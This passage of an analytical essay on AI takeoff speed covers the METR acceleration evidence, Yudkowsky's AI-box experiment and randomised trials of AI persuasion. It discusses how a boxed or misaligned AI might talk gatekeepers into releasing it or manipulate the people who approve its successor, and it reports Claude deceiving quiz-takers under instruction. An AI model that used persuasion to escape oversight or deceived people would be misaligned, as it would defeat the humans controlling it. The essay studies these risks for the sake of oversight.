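Swapping 1.5 and 1.3 makes the difference between a year and a half and five years, an uncomfortably large gap given that nobody can measure either quantity precisely. The model also doesn't specify how many doublings separate roughly human-level AI from superintelligence. Ten doublings multiply effective compute about a thousandfold, which might be more than enough or far too little.

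### What "weeks or hours" would require

If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take at least three months, whatever *r* is. For ten doublings to fit into four weeks, the first must take less than five days if *r* is 0.87, or two weeks if *r* is 0.5. For ten to fit into a weekend, the first must take about eight hours if *r* is 0.87, or a day if *r* is 0.5.

Another way to get a very short rise is to start the clock later. Suppose each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the system reaches roughly human level only after the fifth. The remaining five take less than six days. This would be foom, but it would come after almost six months of steadily shortening doublings, and anyone measuring them would have a warning.

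Developers can already make small updates to a model every few hours. In the discussion that 张 reports, Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten describes how the software company Cursor tests its coding model every five hours and deploys the new version if it has improved. But O'Neill adds that, with most methods, hundreds of such updates make a model lose abilities it learned earlier. Millidge says this is why companies eventually train a new base model. The participants expect the time between new models to shrink from three months to a week, a day and eventually an hour. Foom within days would require a new model about every day or every hour.

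A further obstacle is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple formula in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. Under this formula, if the stock of chips is fixed, research labour must rise fourfold to double the speed of research. Nobody can build a large data centre in a few weeks, so a foom that short would have to run on roughly the chips available at the start.

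By this formula, the 13% row requires about 1,500 times as much research labour during the tenth doubling as during the first. The top row, which is the fastest, requires about 30 million times as much. Copies of an AI system can supply a lot of labour, but they run on chips too. The best reply from defenders of foom is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. If a superhuman researcher can learn from one experiment what now takes a hundred, the formula is too pessimistic. Nobody has yet seen such a researcher at work, so whether one could do this is still a guess.

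### The acceleration at Anthropic

The best evidence about the loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a news report, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI.

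METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. That score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

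The estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, unlike persuading a wary engineer, so a doubled pace on the index does not imply a doubled pace in manipulation.

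Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The conclusion may therefore have more support than the published numbers give it, but outsiders cannot check.

If AI really has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have increased researchers' effective labour by much more. Cotra reasons that better algorithms are only one source of progress, so researchers must be finding them two to three times as fast. With fixed computing power for experiments, that requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra roughly estimates that effective labour today is ten times as high. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

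Code output is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the true gain. Kwa (2026), also of METR, calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output if the code is as good and as concise as before, though others at METR disagree.

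### One jump or a continuing acceleration

Even if the pace has doubled, we can't infer *r* from that, because progress could have jumped to a new speed and stayed there, or it could still be accelerating.

The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, that OpenAI's and Anthropic's rates of progress each jumped once. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also reports that the industry's best scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Nobody credited AI agents with that jump, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's models had a similar jump in late 2025, perhaps because the company got the same benefit from reasoning training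 a year or so later.

This explanation is simple and fits METR's lower figure for the whole industry. It fits less well with METR's judgement that AI is now the main cause, but Anthropic redacted the evidence for that judgement.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose Anthropic's effective compute doubled eight times over the past year. If the pace jumped once and has been steady since, each doubling takes a month and a half, and ten more take 15 months. If the time per doubling instead fell smoothly by half over the year, *r* is about 0.92, the next doubling takes about a month, and ten more take seven months. Seven months is at the slow end of what counts as foom, and in neither case would the ten doublings take only weeks or hours.

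METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. Mowshowitz also points out that some informed forecasters had badly underestimated the acceleration. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Such forecasters may underestimate next year's acceleration as well.

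### Reasons to expect a slowdown

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues for doubting that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that such a strong claim needs strong evidence, which its main philosophical defenders, including Bostrom, have not supplied. He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In chip design, for instance, keeping up the historical rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. A process with many steps can go no faster than its slowest step, and physical limits eventually constrain progress. Enormous increases in computing power have also often produced only modest gains in performance.

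In the model above, harder ideas mean a larger *h*, and a slow step limits how large *s* can get. If METR is right about the role of AI, *s* has recently been large enough to outweigh *h*. This is evidence against the view that diminishing returns dominate from the start, but much weaker evidence that *s* will keep outweighing *h* for ten more doublings. Thorstad's objection is therefore stronger against a long explosion than against the acceleration already under way.

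A more technical worry is that some algorithms help much only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical design that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient, but a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Some of the past progress credited to better algorithms would then have depended on having more chips, and such progress would stop if the supply of chips stopped growing. Davidson accepts the argument but thinks the effect is small, given how companies probably measure their progress. He asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

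Data may also limit how quickly an AI system can improve itself. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of the public datasets and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Their runs were tiny by current standards and covered only the first stage of training. Still, if the same holds at larger scale, an AI system that redesigns itself is working on the smaller source of progress, unless it can also make better data.

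John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, describes a more familiar obstacle in the discussion 张 reports. New models astonish people at first, then start to seem slow-witted because they lack judgement. He thinks this cycle may repeat more often than people expect. Yet he also thinks AI might surpass the top human experts at all computer-based intellectual work in three to four years, so he doubts a sudden rise more than an early one.

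### Early arrival and sudden arrival

When superintelligence will arrive is a separate question from how suddenly it will arrive, though forecasts of the two are easy to confuse. One world might reach human-level AI in January 2027 and superintelligence two years later, while another might reach human-level AI in 2045 and superintelligence within a week. Overseers in the first world would have much less time to prepare before human-level AI exists, but they would then have two years with systems between the two levels, about a hundred times as long as overseers in the second.

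The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, recently published a forecast of early arrival. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than trade the AI for the best human team in the world. They put the chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

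METR's assessment was their main reason. They read it as showing that AI now speeds up progress 1.7-fold, which even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed. The shift since then is large and based mostly on one assessment with much of its evidence missing, so it could partly reverse if the next assessment gives a different result.

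One of their simplest methods assumes that progress continues at its recent pace without accelerating further, and it still gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Someone can therefore accept the date and reject foom. Some of their other methods include further acceleration, which they think is likely. Strong feedback from AI research would also make both an early arrival and a sudden one more likely.

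Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this distinction for years. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano predicted that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already transforming the economy. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, which would be very fast by ordinary standards.

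Yudkowsky expected AI abilities to jump more suddenly. His evidence was that humans went to the moon and chimpanzees did not, although human brains are only a few times larger. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology. He argued that companies do aim for useful abilities, so they should find crude versions first and improve them gradually.

Yudkowsky and Christiano recorded one disagreement whose outcome is now known, over whether AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16% chance, and Christiano less than 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky by about two to one on how early the ability would come, but it is little evidence of how suddenly it came, since systems had been improving at competition mathematics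 for years.

Christiano now gives a one in three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow a government could exist within a year, if nobody slows down. If one appeared and world output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would count as fast by his 2018 definition, because output would not first have doubled over four years. But the staff of AI companies might have worked with a long series of gradually stronger models before then. Overseers inside a company need to know how much each model differs from the last, which the economic definition doesn't measure.

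Ege Erdil, a co-author of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* who now works at Google DeepMind, doubts that there will soon be a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep improving AI with a fixed stock of chips until, for example, ten years of progress fit into six months. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of a software-only singularity above 50%.

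Erdil's median has moved too. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he expected human-level general AI to take another three decades. His 10% to 20% is still high enough to worry about. If engineers gave a dam a 10% chance of bursting within three years, the people living below it would want to know how quickly the water would reach them.

### What overseers can see and how long they need

Overseers also need to know that their time is limited. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in the company's models' capabilities. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*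 (2026), Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish expects that as AI takes over more research on algorithms, progress could speed up even if training runs hardly grow.

Algorithmic progress matters here because outsiders can count chips and see data centres but cannot see a better algorithm. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worries that such progress undermines international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. It also lowers one obstacle to foom, though it does not reduce the need for experiments. Kaplan and McCandlish both stress that computing power remains essential to AI research.

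Insiders see more, but they also need time to check. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later. Its main assessment took eleven weeks of on-site work. If the first doubling takes three months and *r* is 0.87, the third and every later doubling would take less time than such an assessment. If *r* is 0.5, the second would too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

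Overseers can choose a slower pace than the technology allows. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their systems well enough. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomes shared measures and writes that companies "must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". But pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and deal with users. A system could become much more persuasive in that stage without getting closer to a limit on pretraining loss.

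Under a limit of this kind, a rise that would have taken six months would instead take as long as the checks do. The limit would also give a misaligned system a reason to try to manipulate the people who decide whether its successor has passed them.

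## Weigh the AI-box experiment

Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment grew out of an argument he kept having. In the early 2000s, people often told him that a dangerous AI would do no harm if its makers sealed it in a computer and spoke to it only by text. As Yudkowsky (2002) recounts in *AI-Box Experiments*, he would usually reply that a mind far above human level would persuade its keepers to let it out. The other person would answer that they could always say no, and that they couldn't imagine anything even such a mind could say to change that. So Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a private chat, with the doubter as gatekeeper, and to pay the doubter $10 if he could not talk his way out after at least two hours.

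### The rules

Yudkowsky wrote the full rules only after the first two games. The players in those games had agreed only to secrecy and a two-hour minimum, though he says he followed the limits that the full rules later set for the AI player in both.

Some of the rules make the AI player's job harder. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper must voluntarily release the AI, so it does not count if the AI player tricks the gatekeeper into typing the words or gets the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint that a real system could use to escape. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character.

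Other rules make the AI player's task easier. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time and cannot consult anyone. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can say that the week has just passed. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and within the game the cure is real. The AI player also provides the results of any test the gatekeeper runs and can invent the AI's backstory. There is only one gatekeeper, who can release the AI without anyone else's approval.

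Afterwards, neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky chose this rule because people who read a transcript would say they wouldn't have fallen for the AI player's tactics, whereas people who don't know what happened can't be so sure.

### The results

Nathan Russell released Yudkowsky in March 2002, and David McFadzean did so in July, with $20 at stake. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky describes three more games, which he played after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first, lost the next two, and then stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

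That makes three releases followed by two refusals. Yudkowsky calls the results of such games "strictly anecdotal evidence", but people who retell the story often leave out the refusals. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, says he was "often able to convince" gatekeepers. In September 2025, The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* mentioned only that at least two gatekeepers had opened the box.

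Other people have played since, with mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported two wins after an earlier loss, although one of the wins was as the gatekeeper. In *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, Tuxedage then lost two games as the AI, against gatekeepers who paid $300 to play and would have paid $750 if they had released him. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch describes losing to a housemate with no money at stake. Datawitch had thought it impossible to lose to anyone short of a superintelligence, but gave in after about four hours.

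### What so few games can show

Three releases in five games is a rate of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 15% to 95%. If the true rate were 15%, there would be only a 2% to 3% chance of three or more releases in five games. If it were 95%, three or fewer would be about as unlikely. Almost any rate in between is reasonably consistent with the results.

Even that interval assumes that the gatekeepers were a random sample of some larger group, but they were volunteers. Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only against people who wanted to box a superhuman AI and said they couldn't imagine it persuading them. He relaxed this policy for the high-stakes games, whose gatekeepers seemed to him more curious than convinced. The game also lacks the safeguards of a controlled trial. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), for example, researchers registered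 their plans in advance, assigned people at random and gave some of them a neutral conversation for comparison.

The money at stake may well affect the outcome, but the evidence is thin. Both of Yudkowsky's losses came in the last three of his five games, when thousands of dollars were at stake, and Tuxedage's two paid losses fit the same pattern. But if the stakes had no effect and Yudkowsky was going to lose two of the five games anyway, both losses would still fall among the last three 30% of the time.

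Adding the later games to the total would not help much, because nobody knows how many games have gone unreported. One reader of Datawitch's account had won as gatekeeper without writing it up, and wondered whether other gatekeepers who won as expected had done the same. Such underreporting could explain why estimates differ so widely. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* puts the AI player's success rate at about half, while Tuxedage describes AI wins as rare exceptions among a great many games. For example, if 10 of 100 games end in release, and players report every release but only one refusal in nine, the public record will show 10 releases and 10 refusals.

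Secrecy keeps outsiders from knowing why a gatekeeper released the AI. The gatekeeper might have found the argument within the game convincing, or might have wanted the public to take AI risk more seriously. We would learn something about a real gatekeeper only in the first case. When one gatekeeper wanted to stay anonymous, Tuxedage partly solved this problem by having another player read the log and confirm that both sides had kept to the rules. Datawitch defends full secrecy, arguing that the players would have talked differently if they had expected an audience. They probably would have, but a company guarding a real system would want every new gatekeeper to study the transcripts of earlier failures.

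### The modest claim and the strong one

The releases do undermine the doubters' reasoning. The doubters couldn't think of an argument that would persuade them, and inferred that none existed. But at least three people who felt this sure, including Datawitch, then gave in to an ordinary human. Unless these reports are false, a person can persuade some confident people in an evening, and failing to imagine a winning argument is a poor guide to whether you would resist one.

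Some gatekeepers who held out came to much the same view. Before their games, Tuxedage's two paying opponents put his chance of winning at 2% and below 1%. Afterwards, one thought he would beat an average person 80% of the time, and the other thought 90%. These are subjective estimates, and Tuxedage wonders whether the gatekeepers were impressed partly because they had paid so much to play.

The foom argument often relies on a much stronger claim, that a superintelligence could persuade almost anyone, which is close to the near-total control described earlier. *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018), a paper on the danger of reading messages from aliens, presents a version of this claim as something "current research indicates". But no superintelligence has ever played the AI in the experiment. Yudkowsky won against only a few people who chose to play,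 which is too little evidence to conclude that almost anyone could be persuaded. His losses don't refute the claim either, because a superintelligence might have won those games.

The releases should still make a reader slightly more confident in the strong claim, since they are somewhat more likely if human resistance is generally weak. Suppose someone thinks a record like Yudkowsky's is 1.6 times as likely if the strong claim is true as if it is false. If they gave the claim a 10% chance before hearing of the game, they should now give it about 15%. Someone who goes from 10% to 90% is treating the game as a demonstration of a claim it did not test.

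### More than one gatekeeper

The experiment's rule giving a single person sole authority matters most for real oversight. Yudkowsky suggested variants with a committee but said he had no time for them and left them to others.

If we take his success rate at face value, each gatekeeper yields with probability 0.6. If three gatekeepers decide independently and all must agree to a release, the probability of release is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22. This probability depends heavily on the voting rule, as the table shows.

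| Who must agree to a release | Each yields with probability 0.1 | Each yields with probability 0.6 | Each yields with probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0.27 | 0.94 | Almost 1 |
| Two of three | 0.03 | 0.65 | Almost 1 |
| All three | 0.001 | 0.22 | 0.97 |

With gatekeepers this weak, a majority vote is slightly worse than one gatekeeper alone, and giving each of three people their own key is far worse. Requiring unanimity helps a lot against a persuader who wins 60% of the time, but hardly at all against one who wins 99% of the time.

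However, the gatekeepers may not decide independently. They may share a profession, a set of beliefs and a boss, so an argument that works on one is likely to work on the others. The first to give in may start persuading the rest, who trust a colleague more than a machine. They may also face the same emergency. Suppose that half the time there is an epidemic and the system offers a cure, so each gatekeeper yields with probability 0.95. The rest of the time, each yields with probability 0.25. The average is still 0.6, but the chance that all three yield is now about 0.44, about twice what it would be if they decided independently.

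Dependence can also help the gatekeepers. If the system tells one of them that a release would be temporary and another that it would be permanent, they can catch the lie by comparing what they were told. One of Yudkowsky's untried variants would test this by letting the AI speak to each gatekeeper in secret and letting each gatekeeper report the conversation to the others, truthfully or not. This would be far more useful than another game with one gatekeeper.

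### Does a human stand-in understate the danger?

Datawitch argues that the game is too easy for the gatekeeper. A real gatekeeper would face something far more capable than a housemate, and might have to talk to it for eight hours a day rather than four hours once. If the gatekeeper had a 1% chance of giving in each day, independently of the other days, the chance of a release within 250 working days would be about 92%. In practice, the daily chance is probably lower for someone who has already refused 200 times. A real system could also escape through a trick that the game's rules forbid, such as a harmless-looking design with a hidden purpose.

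On the other hand, nothing terrible happens when a gatekeeper in the game gives in. Datawitch knew that the "AI" was in another room of the same home. A real gatekeeper could end the conversation, sleep on it or send a supposed cure to a laboratory, whose answer would not come from the system under test. A real system also could not invent its own history by simply declaring that its makers had taken every precaution.

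*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* adds that the gatekeepers were the wrong people for the job, because many had thought a lot about strange AI scenarios and took pride in changing their minds when they heard a good argument. The essay's author doubts that Yudkowsky could, in a few hours, talk a prison guard into releasing him, and suggests choosing guards or spies, who are trained not to change their minds. One commenter replied that a guard who lets a prisoner go would almost certainly be punished, while most prisoners have little to offer. Another pointed out that an AI's gatekeeper might be arrested too.

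But a superintelligence could offer much more than a prisoner can, so the effect of real stakes is hard to predict. In the game, money only gives the gatekeeper a reason to refuse. One reader of Datawitch's account offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that they could hold out as gatekeeper. A player with that much to lose has good reason to type "no" even if the argument for release is excellent. A real gatekeeper would have far stronger reasons to refuse, but might also believe that refusing would let thousands of patients die.

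The game probably understates the danger when one person must chat with a superintelligence for hours and can release it alone, because the system's greater skill and extra time would be hard to offset. But a developer could instead require several approvals, outside tests and a week's delay before any release. The rules of the game excluded all of these, so the human player's success rate is weak evidence of the system's chances against them.

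## Weigh the measurements of AI persuasion

The box experiment showed that people can lose arguments they felt sure of winning, but a handful of games isn't enough to measure how far AI systems move people's opinions. Randomised trials with thousands of participants can measure this in a narrower form, usually how much one short conversation changes a stranger's mind.

### How a persuasion trial works

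Suppose researchers want to know how well a chatbot argues for building more nuclear power stations. Participants rate their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. A computer randomly assigns each person to talk with the persuader or to have a control chat about something unrelated. Say both groups start at an average of 45, and the persuader group ends at 60 while the control group ends at 47. The effect is the persuader group's 15-point rise minus the control group's 2-point rise, or 13 percentage points (pp). Researchers subtract the control group's rise because people's answers drift a little when they give them twice. Since only chance decided who talked to whom, little else could explain the remaining difference.

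### AI systems against expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* is the best comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. It covers four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, and was led by Kobi Hackenburg of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In three of the experiments, an AI system or a person argued for a position on one of ten British policy questions, typically for 14 minutes. Participants did not know whether they were talking to an AI or a person.

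| Human persuaders | What they had in their favour | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | No special training | 8.2 pp |
| Elite debaters | World championship experience, research, live practice, £1,000 bonuses | 4.6 pp |
| Coached elite debaters | The same, plus practice against the AI that had beaten them | 4.1 pp |
| Professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each, and the issues a week ahead | 5.9 pp |

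Counting only the AI conversations from the debaters' own experiment widens the gap between the debaters and the AI to 6.0 percentage points. The canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points compared with the control chat, and the AI moved it nearly twice as far.

The fourth experiment measured how much money people donated. Each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence per person and the AI by about 21 pence.

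This experiment was worth running because changing people's opinions doesn't always change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour, but also suggested that conversations full of information, which change opinions best, are less effective at getting people to act. The researchers therefore told the AI in the donation experiment to focus on what each donation would achieve.

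No individual human in the policy experiments did better than the AI's average. The humans also hardly differed from one another, with an estimated spread of about 0.7 percentage points between persuaders of the same class. It seems likelier that fifteen minutes of typing to a stranger leaves little room for exceptional skill to show than that people vary so little in persuasive skill. The trial also included no experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians, so beating every human in it is weaker evidence of superhuman persuasion than it sounds.

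### Thirty-seven claims in a quarter of an hour

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 percentage points and it only tied the coached debaters. Word for word, it therefore argued about as well as a coached champion, and its lead came from how much it could write.

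The researchers think the important quantity is the number of checkable claims a persuader makes. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so false claims seem to have helped about as much as true ones. Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

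This evidence is only suggestive, because the restricted AI also wrote less and replied more slowly, and either change could have affected the results. The researchers had told the models to persuade by giving information, so a word limit limited what they did best. A model trained to persuade in fifty words might still beat the debaters. It is also unclear why more claims would help. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a person cares about, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

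If claims are what matters, though, a better system has little room to become more persuasive by making more of them. The relationship is roughly logarithmic, and tripling the claims from 12 to 37 was associated with a gain of about 4 percentage points. At that rate, doubling the AI's average effect of 13.9 points would take about 1,500 claims in one conversation. Six messages of 294 words each already take about seven minutes to read. A much stronger persuader would have to find another method, such as choosing better claims, building a relationship over months or producing evidence that looks sound but isn't.

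### Training matters more than size

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), the study that first linked persuasion to claims, also tested what makes some models more persuasive than others. In it, 19 models talked with 76,977 people in Britain about 707 political issues.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with a gain of about 1.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for pretraining. Among models that companies had trained further with their own methods, size made no reliable difference. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and apparently of equal size, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 percentage points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

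The researchers also tried training for persuasion directly. They built a scoring model that predicted how far each possible reply would shift the listener, had the chatbot draft at least twelve replies at every turn, and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 percentage points for open models, which anyone can download and modify, but only about 0.6 points for the leading commercial ones. It also made a small open model, of a kind that can run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Today's kind of persuasive ability is therefore hard to confine to a few large companies. That weakens any plan that relies on keeping the ability scarce, but it also makes it less likely that only one system would have it, as the local version of foom requires.

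Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Two techniques from psychology did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which recasts a position in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and personal stories. Tailoring the conversation to information about the person added less than half a point on average.

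That last result matters for the foom argument, which often involves a system that studies its target and finds the exact words that will work. If people differed greatly in what persuades them, information about them should have helped more. But the models were given only a person's opinions, their reasons and a few facts such as age and party. A system that had processed two years of an engineer's messages would have much more information, and no trial has tested such a system.

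The most persuasive settings also produced more falsehoods. When told to use information, the newer GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a developer who combined the best model, instructions and training could shift people's views by about 16 percentage points on average, and by 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start. A 26-point shift is large for a single conversation. Someone who began at 20 would, on average, end just short of the middle of the scale.

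### Deceiving people who pay for their mistakes

Most of these conversations would not count as manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves "persuasion" for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. The policy trials mostly fit that description, although some of the reasons were false.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested deception directly. They gave 888 people a ten-question quiz with two choices per question and paid them for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone. The others chatted with a human or with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and this persuader tried to steer them to the right answer on some questions and to the wrong one on others. The human persuaders earned money for succeeding.

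| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right answer | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78% | 62% |
| Claude | 82% | 55% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. Claude's deception therefore turned about 15 answers in every 100 from right to wrong, or roughly one in five of those people would have got right alone. Human deceivers turned about half as many. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was no more persuasive than humans overall but was still better at deceiving.

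Claude's advantage over the human persuaders shrank as the quiz went on. At the start, people followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than the humans' advice. Claude's rate then fell by about one point with each question, while the humans' rate did not fall. Nearly all of Claude's decline came on questions where it was arguing for the wrong answer. After someone had seen through one of Claude's deceptions, by staying at least 80% confident in the right answer, they followed its advice 60% of the time instead of 73%. Seeing through a human persuader's deception made almost no difference to how often people followed that persuader's advice.

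People who catch a deception may simply know more, which would also make them follow less advice. But the same pattern should then have appeared with human persuaders, so the quiz takers probably did learn to distrust Claude. This is evidence against the part of the manipulation assumption that says the system would not get caught. It is weaker evidence against a patient deceiver, because Claude could not choose when to lie. The researchers randomly assigned it the wrong answer about half the time. A system that could choose might give honest advice on ninety-nine questions and lie on the hundredth, once its target had come to trust it.

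Liu and colleagues also found that some of Claude's advantage seemed to come from using more words of total certainty, such as "completely". But in the larger trial against debaters, the AI used fewer such words than the humans and still won. Sounding certain may help more in a quick quiz, where the listener has little else to judge by, than in a longer argument.

All these trials measure how well a model persuades or deceives when told to, but not how often it would try unprompted. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures the two separately. The foom argument requires both the ability and the inclination to manipulate, and the inclination comes from its premises about misalignment and power-seeking, set out earlier.

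### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg's team contacted the participants in the debater and canvasser trials again, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments re-rated their opinions five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

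So about a seventh of the AI's effect remained. In the 2025 study, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If the effect kept fading at that rate, almost none would be left after ten months, so most of the loss probably comes early and a small part of the effect lasts. The two studies used different models and issues, so this is only a rough picture.

How much the fading matters depends on the system's goal. To keep a hundred recruits loyal for a year, or to keep governments divided, it would have to keep renewing its influence, risking exposure each time. To get released, it needs one person to agree only long enough to type a command, even if that person later regrets it. A waiting period before irreversible decisions would help the overseers by giving the effect time to fade. But nobody has measured how much of the effect is left after a day or a week, and the system might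 be able to keep talking to them during the wait.

### A forecast these trials do not quite test

In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". They particularly have in mind teams of humans, especially teams with simple automated tools. People often remember the prediction as a broader claim that AI would not out-persuade humans, which would already be wrong.

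The policy experiments don't test whether AI can persuade people to act against their interests, because people lose nothing by changing their opinion about British policy. The donation experiment doesn't test it either, since someone who gives 21 pence to Save the Children has hardly acted against their interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discussed an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, and pointed out that people often give to charity voluntarily.

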